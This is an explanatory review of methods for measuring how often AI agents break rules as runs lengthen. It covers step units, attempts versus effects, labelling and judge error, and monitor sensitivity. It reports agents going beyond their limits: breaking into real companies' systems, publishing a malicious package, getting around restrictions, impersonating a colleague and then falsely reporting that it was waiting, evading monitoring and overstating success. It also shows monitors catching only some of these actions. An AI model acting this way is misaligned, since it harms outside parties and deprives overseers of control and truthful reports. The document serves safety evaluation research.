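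The audit covers material from January 2025 to September 2026. Bouke searched preprint listings, conference proceedings and publications by developers and safety institutes, and used two incident databases to find original reports. He also followed citations to and from the first items he found, and stopped when two consecutive rounds of queries produced nothing new. He included an incident only if there was an account of it from the developer, the evaluator or a public body. He included an evaluation only if it let an agent act over more than one step and measured at least one relevant behaviour, such as unauthorised actions or stopping when a task was impossible.

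Bouke then filled in the same form for every evaluation, noting what the study counted as a step, what budget the agent had, whether the agent knew its budget, which outcomes the study recorded, and whether it released records of each step. A script used the answers to determine which hazards an outsider could estimate.

| Finding | Evaluations (of 102) |
|---|---|
| Records an effect outside the permitted scope or a breach of the task's specification | 87 |
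| Treats a safe stop as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Does not separate running out of budget from failure | 79 |
| Does not state whether the agent knows its budget | 90 |
| Releases step-level records, in full or in part | 26 |
| Meets every condition for estimating the full model | 0 |

The evaluations used 17 different units, ranging from a tool call to a minute of clock time, so a reader cannot combine their rates to see how risk develops over a run. In the 79 evaluations that count running out of budget as failure, some "failures" are runs that reached the limit without breaking a rule. Unless a reader can identify those runs and the step at which each one stopped, they cannot tell how many runs were still at risk at later steps.

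The zero at the bottom of the table applies to the full model, which includes safe stops. Estimating only the hazard of a violation requires less. Bouke judges that this hazard is recoverable in 11 of the 26 evaluations with step-level records, though in six of those only after somebody relabels the data. Only four of the 11 also state a budget that a researcher could use to measure how many steps each run was exposed to risk.

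The evaluation that came closest to meeting every condition tested whether an agent's reasoning effort affects its rule-breaking. The data for its 840 released runs measure length in turns, separate exhausted budgets from failures, and include prohibited calls that the software blocked, but they do not record safe stops. The evaluation found no unauthorised call that took effect, and in Bouke's reading it could not have found one, because the test environment blocked the prohibited tools. If so, its data cannot show how the hazard of a completed violation changes.

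Incident reports show that serious violations happen, but they cannot supply a rate, because they describe selected runs that went wrong and omit the comparable runs that did not. Twenty of the 22 incidents had an effect outside the permitted scope, but the reports omit how many attempts came before it and how many the environment blocked. Nine reports leave unclear whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules. Thirteen state that the agent carried on instead of stopping, and five do not mention stopping.

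One incident suggests how much risk can vary between tasks. During a hacking evaluation, OpenAI's agents built an improvised message board and later broke into another company's systems. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, out of 898 in the evaluation, made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This ratio compares tasks, and a hazard can't be calculated because OpenAI's figures don't include the number of attempts. Still, if rule-breaking varies between tasks by anything close to that factor, the twentyfold difference between careful and careless runs in the mixing example is not extreme.

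*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found that none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside its headline score. Most often, the code dropped these runs without showing a count. Other repositories treated them as ordinary failures or logged them elsewhere. Each choice changes the number of runs at risk in a hazard estimate, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell which choice the researchers made.

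### How reliable the audit is

Bouke describes the audit's weaknesses in detail. One person coded all 102 evaluations, and a second coder then answered the same questions for a sample of 30 without seeing the first answers. They agreed 90% of the time on whether an evaluation recorded a violation, but only half the time on what it counted as a step and on whether it released step-level records. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39 for the question about steps and 0.34 for the question about releasing records. These two questions are among the most important to the case about poor records.

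A third pass covered 50 evaluations, including all those with verdicts on step-level hazards, and changed about a fifth of the first coder's answers. The remaining 52 evaluations still have answers from only one coder. The low agreement partly supports the audit's conclusion, since two careful readers should be able to tell what a study means by a step. It also makes the exact counts uncertain, including the count of 17 units.

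Bouke could not determine whether step-level records were available for 43 evaluations, so the true number may be well above 26. He read only the abstracts of six evaluations and read another 29 in part or through secondary sources. He recorded a "no" when an evaluation did not address budget exhaustion, so some of the 79 evaluations may have made the distinction without reporting it. He also chose the questions to suit his own model, and his search was not exhaustive. He reports that none of the evaluations with step-level records would meet every condition, even if he resolved all the partial and undetermined answers in their favour.

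The audit is therefore good evidence that published records are usually inadequate, but weaker evidence about exactly how many are. It also covers only what outsiders can see, so a developer with complete internal logs might be able to estimate a hazard that nobody could calculate from its published results.

### What the sceptics do not show

The hazard may still be measurable with other data. Zhao's proofs about success curves apply to data with one outcome at the end of each run. Researchers who also record whether a run is still correct at a fixed step can compare its first half with its second. Zhao did this and found that errors built up faster in the second half for at least some problems. That finding does not depend on the prefix assumption and requires only that repeated runs of each problem be independent. The same comparison would work for violations if researchers recorded when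 each one happened and had enough of them.

Researchers can remove the obstacle that Bouke describes, and he proposes a standard record for each step. Better records can change what researchers learn from an existing experiment. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the published runs of GAP, a tool-safety benchmark, without running any agent again, and found forbidden tool calls behind 20.6% of the responses that GAP had certified as safe. They could not have found those violations from the original scores alone.

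If runs leave the data only because of violations, a mixture of runs with constant hazards can make the estimated hazard of a first violation fall or stay level, but not rise, because the runs with the highest hazards leave fastest and those that remain are safer on average. A rising estimate would therefore need another cause, such as a real change in the agents' behaviour or in the kind of step they are taking. The estimate could also rise if lower-hazard runs tend to finish their tasks sooner, leaving a larger share of higher-hazard runs at later steps.

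## What counts as a step and as a violation

Researchers have to decide what counts as one step, what counts as one violation, and which step each violation belongs to. Changing these decisions can raise or lower the estimated hazard even when the agents and the mix of runs stay the same.

### Units for a step

A run described by Wang, Wen and colleagues shows how much the units can differ. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Instead, it renamed its own chat account Alex Turner, sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

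The renaming was one violation in 98 actions, or one in two external changes (the other change was the misdirected message). The run lasted 22 minutes, so the rate by time was about 0.045 violations per minute.

Most of the actions came after the violation. If each turn of waiting took one action, the agent renamed the account within its first 17 actions. The other 81 actions don't belong in the denominator of a hazard, because the run was no longer at risk of a first violation. Including them makes the agent look almost six times safer.

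Each common unit suits some purposes and misleads in others.

| Unit | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Follows the points at which an agent acts | One call may read a line of a file, and another may change thousands of records |
| Turn (one reply from the model) | Follows the points at which the model decides what to do | A turn may contain several tool calls or none |
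| Token | Tracks how much text the model has to handle | A wordier explanation of the same action counts as more exposure |
| Clock time | Suits an operator who checks on the agent every hour | Includes waiting, and faster hardware raises the rate per minute |
| Human-equivalent minute | Allows comparison between different kinds of task | Describes the task, so an efficient run and a struggling one get the same length |
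| External change | Leaves out steps that change nothing | Misses violations such as reading private data |

A run can also be long when measured in one unit and short in another. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple. RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, limits agents by clock time instead, giving them up to eight hours.

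Some studies avoid defining a step by counting whole interactions, but an agent that does nothing cannot make a forbidden tool call. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models and found that the share of interactions without an attempted forbidden call ranged from 21% to 80%. Claude used no tools in 74% of its interactions, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among interactions with at least one tool call, that share ranged only from 11% to 24%. The models differed much more in how often they used tools than in how often they broke the rules when using them.

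### How the unit creates or hides a rise

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 0.2% per tool call. If it makes one call per turn early in a run and four per turn later, the hazard per turn rises from 0.2% to about 0.8%, although no call has become riskier. Conversely, if an agent starts by reading files in batches of four and later makes changes one at a time, the hazard per call could quadruple while the hazard per turn stays about the same.

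| | Hazard per call, early and late | Calls per turn, early and late | Hazard per turn, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent rise | 0.2%, 0.2% | 1, 4 | 0.2%, 0.8% |
| Hidden rise | 0.2%, 0.8% | 4, 1 | 0.8%, 0.8% |

The violation rate per token can even fall when the hazard per call rises. If the hazard per call doubles from 0.2% to 0.4% while the agent goes from writing 500 tokens per call to 1,500, the rate per 1,000 tokens drops from 0.4% to about 0.27%.

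These examples treat each tool call as a separate chance to go wrong, but the calls may not be separate. A model that issues four calls in one reply has chosen all four before seeing any of the results, so the unit of decision may be the reply. If an agent's hazard stayed at 0.2% per reply while it went from one call per reply to four, its hazard per call would fall from 0.2% to 0.05%, and it would seem to have become safer.

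Researchers can compare turns at the same stage of a run to test whether the risk of a violation is closer to constant per call or constant per reply. If it is constant per call, turns with four calls should contain a first violation about four times as often as turns with one similar call. If it is constant per reply, the two rates should be about the same.

Bouke, whose audit found 17 units in use, argues that a study should fix its unit in advance and use it in every condition. Otherwise a researcher could try several units and publish the one that gives the most striking curve. Other people can recalculate the hazard in a different unit if the log records every tool call with its turn, time and tokens used. A study that can publish only a rate per turn should at least report how the number of calls per turn changed during the run.

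### Retries make runs longer

The number of steps in a run depends partly on how well the run goes. Wang, Wen and colleagues distinguish the required horizon, the number of operations a task needs, from the realised horizon, the number the agent performs. Repeated failures can turn a task that needs 20 operations into a run of 80.

With a constant hazard of 0.2% per call, an agent that completes the 20 operations without a retry has about a 3.9% chance of a violation. An agent that needs four calls for each operation has about a 14.8% chance, only because its errors lead to more calls. A researcher who divided by the 20 required operations would get a rate of about 0.8% per operation for the second agent and 0.2% for the first.

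Retries also make it harder to compare the same step across runs. At step 60, one agent may be on the sixtieth operation of a long task while another is on its fourth attempt at the fifteenth operation of a short one. Averaging over both mixes different stages of work and different amounts of difficulty. If failed attempts make agents more willing to break rules, the average hazard will rise with step number even if the hazard stays constant for agents whose work goes smoothly. The rise would be real for the agents that struggle, but it would be caused by their failed attempts rather than the length of the run.

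Similarly, an operator choosing a call limit knows the task and the budget before a run starts, but not how many calls the run will use. They can use the hazard per call to estimate the risk of allowing 80 calls. Comparing finished short runs with finished long ones partly measures how hard the tasks turned out to be.

### Attempts and effects

An agent may try to delete a production database and fail because it lacks permission. Whether that counts as a violation depends on the rule. A ban on running the command covers the attempt, while a ban on changing the database may cover only a successful deletion. Bouke separates the two with a simple product:

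e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its permitted scope at a given step, b is the chance that the environment lets such an attempt take effect, and e is the hazard of an attempt being made and taking effect at that step. All three are conditional on the run still being under way and on what has happened in it so far. A blocked attempt does not end the run, so the agent may try again.

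If a stays at 1% and b rises, the agent appears to get worse. Suppose the environment lets through 10% of prohibited attempts at first and 50% after the agent receives credentials for the live system. The hazard of an effect then rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, although the agent is no more inclined to break the rule. Conversely, if a rises from 1% to 4% while tighter permissions cut b from 40% to 10%, the hazard of an effect stays at 0.4% even though the agent attempts prohibited actions four times as often.

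Separating a, the share of at-risk runs that attempt a violation, from b, the share of attempts that succeed, requires a record of blocked attempts. If 10,000 runs are at risk at some step, and the environment blocks 90 attempts and lets 10 through, then a is 1% and b is 10%. If only the 10 successful attempts were recorded, a could be anything from 0.1% to 100%. Of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit, 23 distinguish blocked attempts from successful ones, 12 of them only partly.

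Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured both attempted violations and violations that took effect. They gave agents a tool for transferring money in a simulated bank whose rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting payments to get around that limit. On tasks that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted prohibited transfers in 82% of runs, and prohibited transfers took effect in 41%.

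The 82% comes from a version of the bank that blocked prohibited transfers and the 41% from a version that let them through, so dividing one by the other does not give b. Bouke treats the two figures as coming from the same runs, which would make b 50%. Nothing in the permissive version should have stopped an attempt, so b there was presumably close to 1 and the agent must have made fewer recorded attempts. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to enforcement, but the permissive version enforced nothing. The figures do show how much a result can depend on what a study counts.

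Another evaluation in Bouke's audit recorded both attempts and successes. One model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, or about 13% of the runs with an attempt. The success rate per attempt would be lower if the model tried more than once in some runs.

Even with good records, a and b each depend on both the agent and the environment. Bouke warns that an agent's attempts (a) depend on what the environment offers and on earlier blocks, while the chance of success (b) depends on what the agent chooses to try. OpenAI reported an incident from May 2026 in which an agent could not reach the material it needed. Its first unauthorised route failed, but an unintended write through another channel succeeded. Here b rose because the agent's search found a weaker point in the environment, not because the environment had become more permissive.

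### One violation or several

A hazard counts only the first violation in each run, but studies of repeat violations need a rule for when one violation ends and the next begins. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) assembled 596 records of agent runs in *HINTBench* to test whether judges can find unsafe behaviour. The 430 unsafe runs contain 978 unsafe steps, so counting every unsafe step gives more than twice the total from counting only the first in each run. This ratio does not show how often agents repeat violations in practice, because the researchers planted between one and three faults in each of the 400 synthetic unsafe runs.

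Counting every forbidden step is most misleading when an agent carries out one plan over many steps. Suppose 1,000 runs last 200 steps each. In the first 100 steps, ten agents each delete one protected file. In the last 100 steps, ten other agents each decide to clear a protected folder and delete 20 files one by one. Each half has ten first violations, so the hazard of a first violation stays almost level at about 0.01% per step. But the number of forbidden deletions rises from 10 to 200, which looks like a twentyfold escalation.

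Treating each plan as one violation removes that jump, but it can hide later decisions to continue. An agent that deletes 20 files without interruption may have made one decision. If it receives a warning after the fifth file and carries on, it has arguably made another. One workable rule is to count a new violation whenever the agent continues after new information that should have stopped it, such as a blocked call or a reminder from the user.

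Existing studies count violations differently. HINTBench counts two unsafe steps when an agent tries to edit a document without permission and then reports that the edit succeeded. In their study of failed runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues group a fault and the steps that follow from it into one episode, and record a second episode only if its cause is independent. A data set that counts each unsafe step may show frequent repeat violations where one that counts episodes shows none.

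### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Sometimes no single step breaks the rule. In Yu and colleagues' bank, an agent that needed to move $2,000 proposed two transfers of $1,000. Each was within the limit, but together they broke the ban on splitting payments. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each operation looks routine, but the last one exposes confidential data.

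Rules of this kind can produce a rising hazard even if the agent behaves identically at every step. Suppose a rule allows one $1,000 payment to a new supplier per run but forbids a second, and the agent has a constant chance p of making such a payment at each step. It can break the rule only if it has already made one payment, so the hazard is p multiplied by the share of clean runs with one payment behind them:

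h(t) = p × (t − 1)p / (1 − p + (t − 1)p)

With p = 5%, the hazard climbs steeply.

| Step | Share of clean runs with one payment already made | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 32% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 72% | 3.6% |

The hazard of breaking this rule does rise, and operators should account for that, but the agent has not become more reckless. When the hazard is calculated separately for runs with and without an earlier payment, it stays at 5% in the first group and zero in the second. Mixing such cumulative rules with rules that a single action can break tends to make the combined hazard rise.

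### Unclear rules

People may also disagree about whether an action broke a rule. If a user asks an agent to compare three hotels and it books one, the agent has clearly exceeded its instructions. If the user asks it to book a hotel and it does so without confirming the price, the booking was authorised but the agent may have skipped a required check. HINTBench treats both as unsafe but puts them in different categories. A study whose only rule is "do nothing without authorisation" might count just the first.

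The same action can count as a violation in one study and a safe outcome in another. In a test that Anthropic described when it released Claude 4, an agent that found apparent wrongdoing contacted regulators and the media on its own initiative. Bouke classifies this as outside the permitted scope because the operator had not approved it. A researcher who counted any appeal to outside authorities as a safe stop would record no violation.

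Some researchers decide in advance how to label doubtful cases. HINTBench instructs its judge models to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt. Lin and colleagues require a concrete hazard, so an action that merely looks sensitive or controversial does not count. These conventions could give different violation rates for the same runs. They could also give different trends if doubtful cases become more or less common as runs go on.

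For example, suppose 10,000 runs are at risk at an early step and 10,000 at a late one. Ten runs clearly break the rule at each step, and another two are doubtful at the early step and ten at the late one. Counting only the clear violations gives a hazard of 0.10% at both steps. Including the doubtful ones gives a rise from 0.12% to 0.20%. Publishing both results would show readers that the trend depends entirely on how the study treats doubtful cases.

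Discarding the doubtful cases does not solve the problem. Three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidate runs for HINTBench and agreed unanimously on whether to accept or reject 816 of them (71%). Wang, Hou and colleagues kept only the runs that all three accepted. This makes sense for testing judges, which requires clear answers to score against. In a study of hazards, the same policy could hide a real rise in the hazard if agents usually get into difficulty by entering situations that their rules do not clearly cover.

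### Origin and symptom

A violation can begin long before anyone could notice it. An agent may misread a rule at step 10, write the mistake into its plan, act on the plan at step 60 and cause visible damage at step 90. Whether the risk appears to fall early or late in the run depends on which of these steps is recorded as the violation.

Wang, Wen and colleagues measured such gaps in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run, they recorded the origin, meaning the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and the symptom, meaning the step that delivered the wrong answer or ended the run. In the 88 runs from the Who&When collection, the origin fell at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median distance from origin to symptom was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run's length. The longest distance was 126 steps.

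In each of these 88 runs, human labellers had already marked a "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The origin came before that step in 37 runs, by a median of three steps, coincided with it in 40, and came after it in 11. When the origin came earlier, the plan or list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, which the agents acted on at the decisive step. When it came later, the labellers had mostly marked a real error that the agents later fixed, while a different fault caused the failure.

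The gap also tended to be larger in longer runs. The origin was within one step of the decisive step in 66% of the short, algorithm-generated runs, but in only 45% of the long, hand-crafted ones. Disagreement about dates may therefore be worst in the long runs that matter most for escalation.

This study is limited as evidence about rule-breaking because the failures were mostly wrong or missing answers, and in 92 of the 95 runs no action touched a shared or outside system. Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and the researchers do not report agreement between human annotators on the origins. The comparison with the decisive steps is only a partial check because the two labels mark different things and need not match.

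Even so, a delay of this size could change the shape of the measured hazard. Suppose runs of 200 steps have a constant 0.1% chance per step that a violation begins, and every violation becomes visible exactly 50 steps later. Dating violations by when they begin gives a constant hazard, but dating them by when they become visible gives a hazard of zero for the first 50 steps and 0.1% after that, as if the risk began only after a quarter of the run. Violations that begin in the last 50 steps become visible only after the run ends, so the share of runs with a recorded violation falls from about 18% to 14%.

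Dating violations to their origin can cause the opposite error. If an agent misreads a rule at step 1 but becomes more likely to act on the mistake as the work goes on, dating every violation to step 1 will hide the rise. The denominator is also a problem, because researchers usually identify an origin by tracing a known failure backwards. Other runs may contain the same wrong assumption without a violation, because the agent corrected it or never needed to act on it. Since an origin is counted only in runs that later went wrong, its rate depends on what happens later and cannot serve as a hazard at that step.

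The symptom may not be something an agent did. In 25 of the 58 hand-crafted Who&When runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The test software then printed a final answer that no agent had written, so dating the failure to that answer would assign it to a step no agent took.

To estimate a hazard of rule-breaking, it is usually most useful to date the violation to the first action that breaks the rule. An observer can identify that action without knowing how the run ends, and it is the last point at which stopping the agent would have prevented the violation. The original mistake and the symptom are still worth recording separately, because a long gap between the mistake and the action gives a supervisor more time to intervene.

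### Labelling the first unsafe step

Lin and colleagues date violations in a similar way. They built DreamGuard, a program that checks each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. To test how early it intervenes, they needed to identify the first hazard step in each unsafe run, which they define as the earliest proposed action that would cause a concrete hazard if carried out. This definition therefore includes attempts. When a violation builds up over several steps, the first hazard step is the action that completes it, such as creating the public link.

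One of the four benchmarks already had labels for each step. For the other three, GPT-5.1 suggested labels, two people reviewed them independently, and the researchers settled disagreements. The reviewers chose the same step in 80% to 88% of cases and were within one step in 90% to 95%. These figures may overstate the method's reliability if both reviewers started from the same suggestion. The researchers also left runs without a clear boundary out of their timing results, so those results cover only violations that people could place at a specific step.

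HINTBench instead labels every unsafe step according to what directly went wrong there, regardless of its later consequences. One of its example runs, 23 steps long, shows how this can change which step counts as the first violation. At step 11, the agent tells a user that the January rent payment was $1,300, although the bank's records show $1,200. Later, an attempt to update the user's address times out, and at step 21 the agent changes the scheduled rent payment as if nothing had failed. HINTBench marks both steps as unsafe. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, the misstatement probably wouldn't count, because it changes nothing in the account, and the first hazard would be at step 21, if there were one at all.

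In HINTBench, pairs of annotators agreed 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54, on whether to accept or reject a whole run. A separate test better measures how well people can identify when violations occur. Three trained people looked for the unsafe steps without seeing the official labels and found 89% of them, with a match allowed anywhere within three steps. HINTBench numbers every message as a step, including those from users and tools, so three steps may be only one or two actions by the agent.

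Misdating a violation by a step or two barely affects a hazard averaged over blocks of 50 steps. It matters much more when researchers examine what happened just before or after a particular event. If an agent broke a rule at step 40 and received a warning at step 41, dating the violation to step 42 would make it look as if the agent had ignored the warning.

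## How detection errors distort low rates

A study that defines its steps and violations clearly still needs a judge to find the violations in the records. When violations are rare, a judge that is right about 99.9% of the time can make the measured rate nearly double the true one.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Sensitivity is the share of real violations that a judge flags. Specificity is the share of clean steps that it does not flag, and the false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity.

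Suppose agents take 100,000 steps with a true violation rate of 0.1%, which means 100 violations and 99,900 clean steps. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90 of the violations. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 100 clean steps. The measured rate is then 190 in 100,000, or 0.19%, and more than half of the flags are false. In general:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

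False positives matter so much here because clean steps outnumber violations by 999 to 1. If the true rate were 20%, the same judge would measure about 18%, and nearly all of its flags would be correct.

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

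In the example, this is (0.0019 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.1%, as it should be.

The correction needs a very precise figure for the judge's specificity. If a researcher assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1% when it is really 0.2%, the measured rate is 0.29% and the corrected rate is 0.21%, more than twice the true violation rate. If the researcher assumes 0.2% when it is really 0.1%, the corrected rate falls slightly below zero.

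Detection errors also distort estimates of less rare behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions, and severe cases of agents overstating their success in about as many. A false-positive rate of 1% per session would account for half of either figure.

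### Errors that change during a run

A judge's errors can create or hide a trend if they change as records get longer. The table gives three examples.

| | True rate, early and late | Sensitivity, early and late | False-positive rate, early and late | Measured rate, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent rise | 0.1%, 0.1% | 90%, 90% | 0.1%, 0.3% | 0.19%, 0.39% |
| Hidden rise | 0.1%, 0.2% | 90%, 45% | 0%, 0% | 0.09%, 0.09% |
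| Understated rise | 0.1%, 0.2% | 90%, 90% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.19%, 0.28% |

In the first row, the measured rate doubles although the agents' behaviour doesn't change. In the second, the agents become twice as likely to break a rule, but the judge catches half as large a share of the violations, so the measured rate stays the same. In the third, the judge's error rates don't change, but a real doubling looks like a rise of less than 50% because the same false positives are added to both rates.

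Both kinds of error could grow because whether an agent may delete a file at step 300 can depend on something the user wrote at step 5. A judge that overlooks an early permission will flag a legitimate deletion, and one that overlooks an early prohibition will miss a violation. The direction of the error then depends on whether the early messages mostly permitted or forbade actions.

Judging whole runs is another source of apparent escalation. Suppose a judge flags a run whenever any step looks like a violation, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of clean steps. It will then flag about 10% of clean 100-step runs and about 39% of clean 500-step runs. Long runs will look more dangerous even if the judge is equally accurate at every step.

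Missed violations also distort the hazard, which counts only the first violation in each run. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents break a rule at step 10 and again at steps 20 and 30, and the judge catches each violation half the time. It records a first violation at step 10 in about 50 runs, at step 20 in about 25 and at step 30 in about 12. The true hazard after step 10 is zero, but the estimate at step 20 is about 2.6% because the judge records some repeat violations as first ones.

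### When the judge flags nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared an automated judge with people who read every conversation. The agent took food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Most of the problems were quality defects, such as losing track of what was in the customer's cart, but some resembled violations, such as placing an order without a clear confirmation.

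An automated check decided whether each conversation passed. In one batch, it caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it passed all 100, but the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

The judge did detect these defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. Of those notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step, but the judge could score only three qualities: understanding the customer's intent, matching the brand's voice, and personalisation. It filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check ignored all the scores because its designers had connected it only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the check failed 121, all because the agent had not replied, so those failures did not measure the quality of the agent's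 replies.

The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot fix a measured rate of zero. Its numerator becomes specificity − 1, which is zero or negative, so the corrected rate is also zero or below, even though people had found 23 defects. If the check can never flag a quality defect, its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%, so the correction divides zero by zero.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without independent data, finding no violations with such a check puts no limit on the true rate. That is right when the check's sensitivity is unknown. If a researcher had shown that a judge catches 90% of violations, zero flags over many steps would still give an upper limit on the true rate.

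For checks that do flag something, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a measured defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. They present this range as an illustration because they assumed the specificity and measured the sensitivity over recurring problems instead of individual turns. They also chose many test scenarios with defects that span several turns, which the check was worst at catching. It more easily caught problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language. If violations late in an agent's run depend on earlier events more often, the same weakness would hide a rise in the violation rate.

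### A proven minimum beside an estimate

In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) found a way to prove some violations without a judge. They gave agents 30 security tasks that each required finding a secret code. They put the code behind a boundary that the agents' instructions told them not to cross, so an agent that submitted the right code must have broken the rule. In one task, an agent had to check whether an ordinary helpdesk user could read a restricted ticket, but it could get the code only by reassigning the ticket to itself, which the instructions forbade.

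Eight models made 1,440 runs under these rules, and 227 runs ended with the agent submitting the right code, so at least 15.8% of runs had a violation. This count misses any runs in which the agent crossed the boundary without finding the code, or found it and decided not to submit it. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as a judge, therefore read the other 1,213 runs and flagged 331. In 46 of those, the code appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools, so the violation was certain even though the agent never submitted the code.

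To measure the judge's errors, a security expert labelled 50 runs it had flagged and 50 it had not, without seeing its verdicts. The expert found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the unflagged ones. After weighting the sample to match the full set, Caldwell and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90.5%. The table shows the share of runs with a violation before and after the correction.

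| Model | Proven by the code | Proven or flagged by the judge | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 30.0% | 22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2% | 65.6% | 61.9% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 4.4% | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| All eight models | 15.8% | 38.8% | 32% |

Publishing all three figures lets readers see how much each result depends on the judge. For Trinity, the judge flagged 9.3% of the runs without a submitted code. The judge's estimated false-positive rate is 9.5%, so the correction treats all of those flags as false positives.

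The specificity depends on the mix of runs as well as on the judge. On an earlier set of 100 runs labelled by five people, the same judge had a specificity of 65.4%. Most of its false positives there were borderline runs that one or two of the five had also marked as violations. If Caldwell and colleagues had used 65.4% in the correction, they would have estimated a negative number of violations among the 1,213 runs, even though 46 of those runs contain proof of a violation.

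The sensitivity of 100% is also less certain than it looks. All 36 violations the expert confirmed came from runs the judge had flagged, so only the sample of 50 unflagged runs could have revealed a miss. If 5% of all unflagged runs contained a violation, the judge's true sensitivity would be about 84%, but a sample of 50 would still contain no violations about 8% of the time.

These errors are tolerable when a third of runs contain a violation. If only one run in 1,000 contained one, a judge with a specificity of 90.5% would flag nearly 10% of runs, and about 99% of its flags would be false. Caldwell and colleagues also warn that the errors may vary with the length of a run. They report one sensitivity and one specificity for runs of all lengths, so their audit cannot show whether the judge is less accurate on longer runs.

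### Anthropic's search for break-ins

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day.

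The incidents took place in six runs, and Claude attacked the same company in four of them. In each run, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

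To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant records, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company noticed the gap in August while preparing material for METR. In the missing transcripts, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents, now covering seven runs, and no others as severe.

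These searches show that at least seven runs included a serious break-in, but they don't give a rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The second figure is almost 3,000 times lower because the wider search added a huge number of transcripts, most of which probably offered no opportunity for a break-in. Calculating a useful rate would require counting the runs in which an agent had an open connection and a reason to look for targets. It would also require counting steps, since the Mythos 5 run alone contained 1,881 actions.

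The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot fix the error caused by the transcripts missing from the July review, because no judge received them. The correction relies on a judge's sensitivity, which measures how well the judge detects violations in the transcripts it receives.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would catch all four only about 6% of the time. But this tests the search only on incidents like those four. Claude never reviewed the roughly 472 million transcripts that the initial scan didn't flag, so the search could have missed a break-in without an obvious sign of internet access. Misses also accumulate across the stages. If the scan catches 90% of incidents and the review catches 80% of those, the search catches 72% overall.

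False positives are a practical problem at this scale. If the review had wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had to check about 9,200 false alarms.

"No others as severe" also does not rule out lesser violations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases the company considers much less severe than the break-ins, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, or got around a restriction to reach data. The search also covered only the company's own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute from its own tests, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

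### One monitor, very different results

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents from the July review. One monitor reads transcripts afterward. Another, part of the coding tool Claude Code, checks each action before the agent takes it.

| Model in the incident | Actions flagged by the monitor that reads transcripts | Actions blocked by the monitor in Claude Code |
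|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 1% | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 50% during the attack | 55% |
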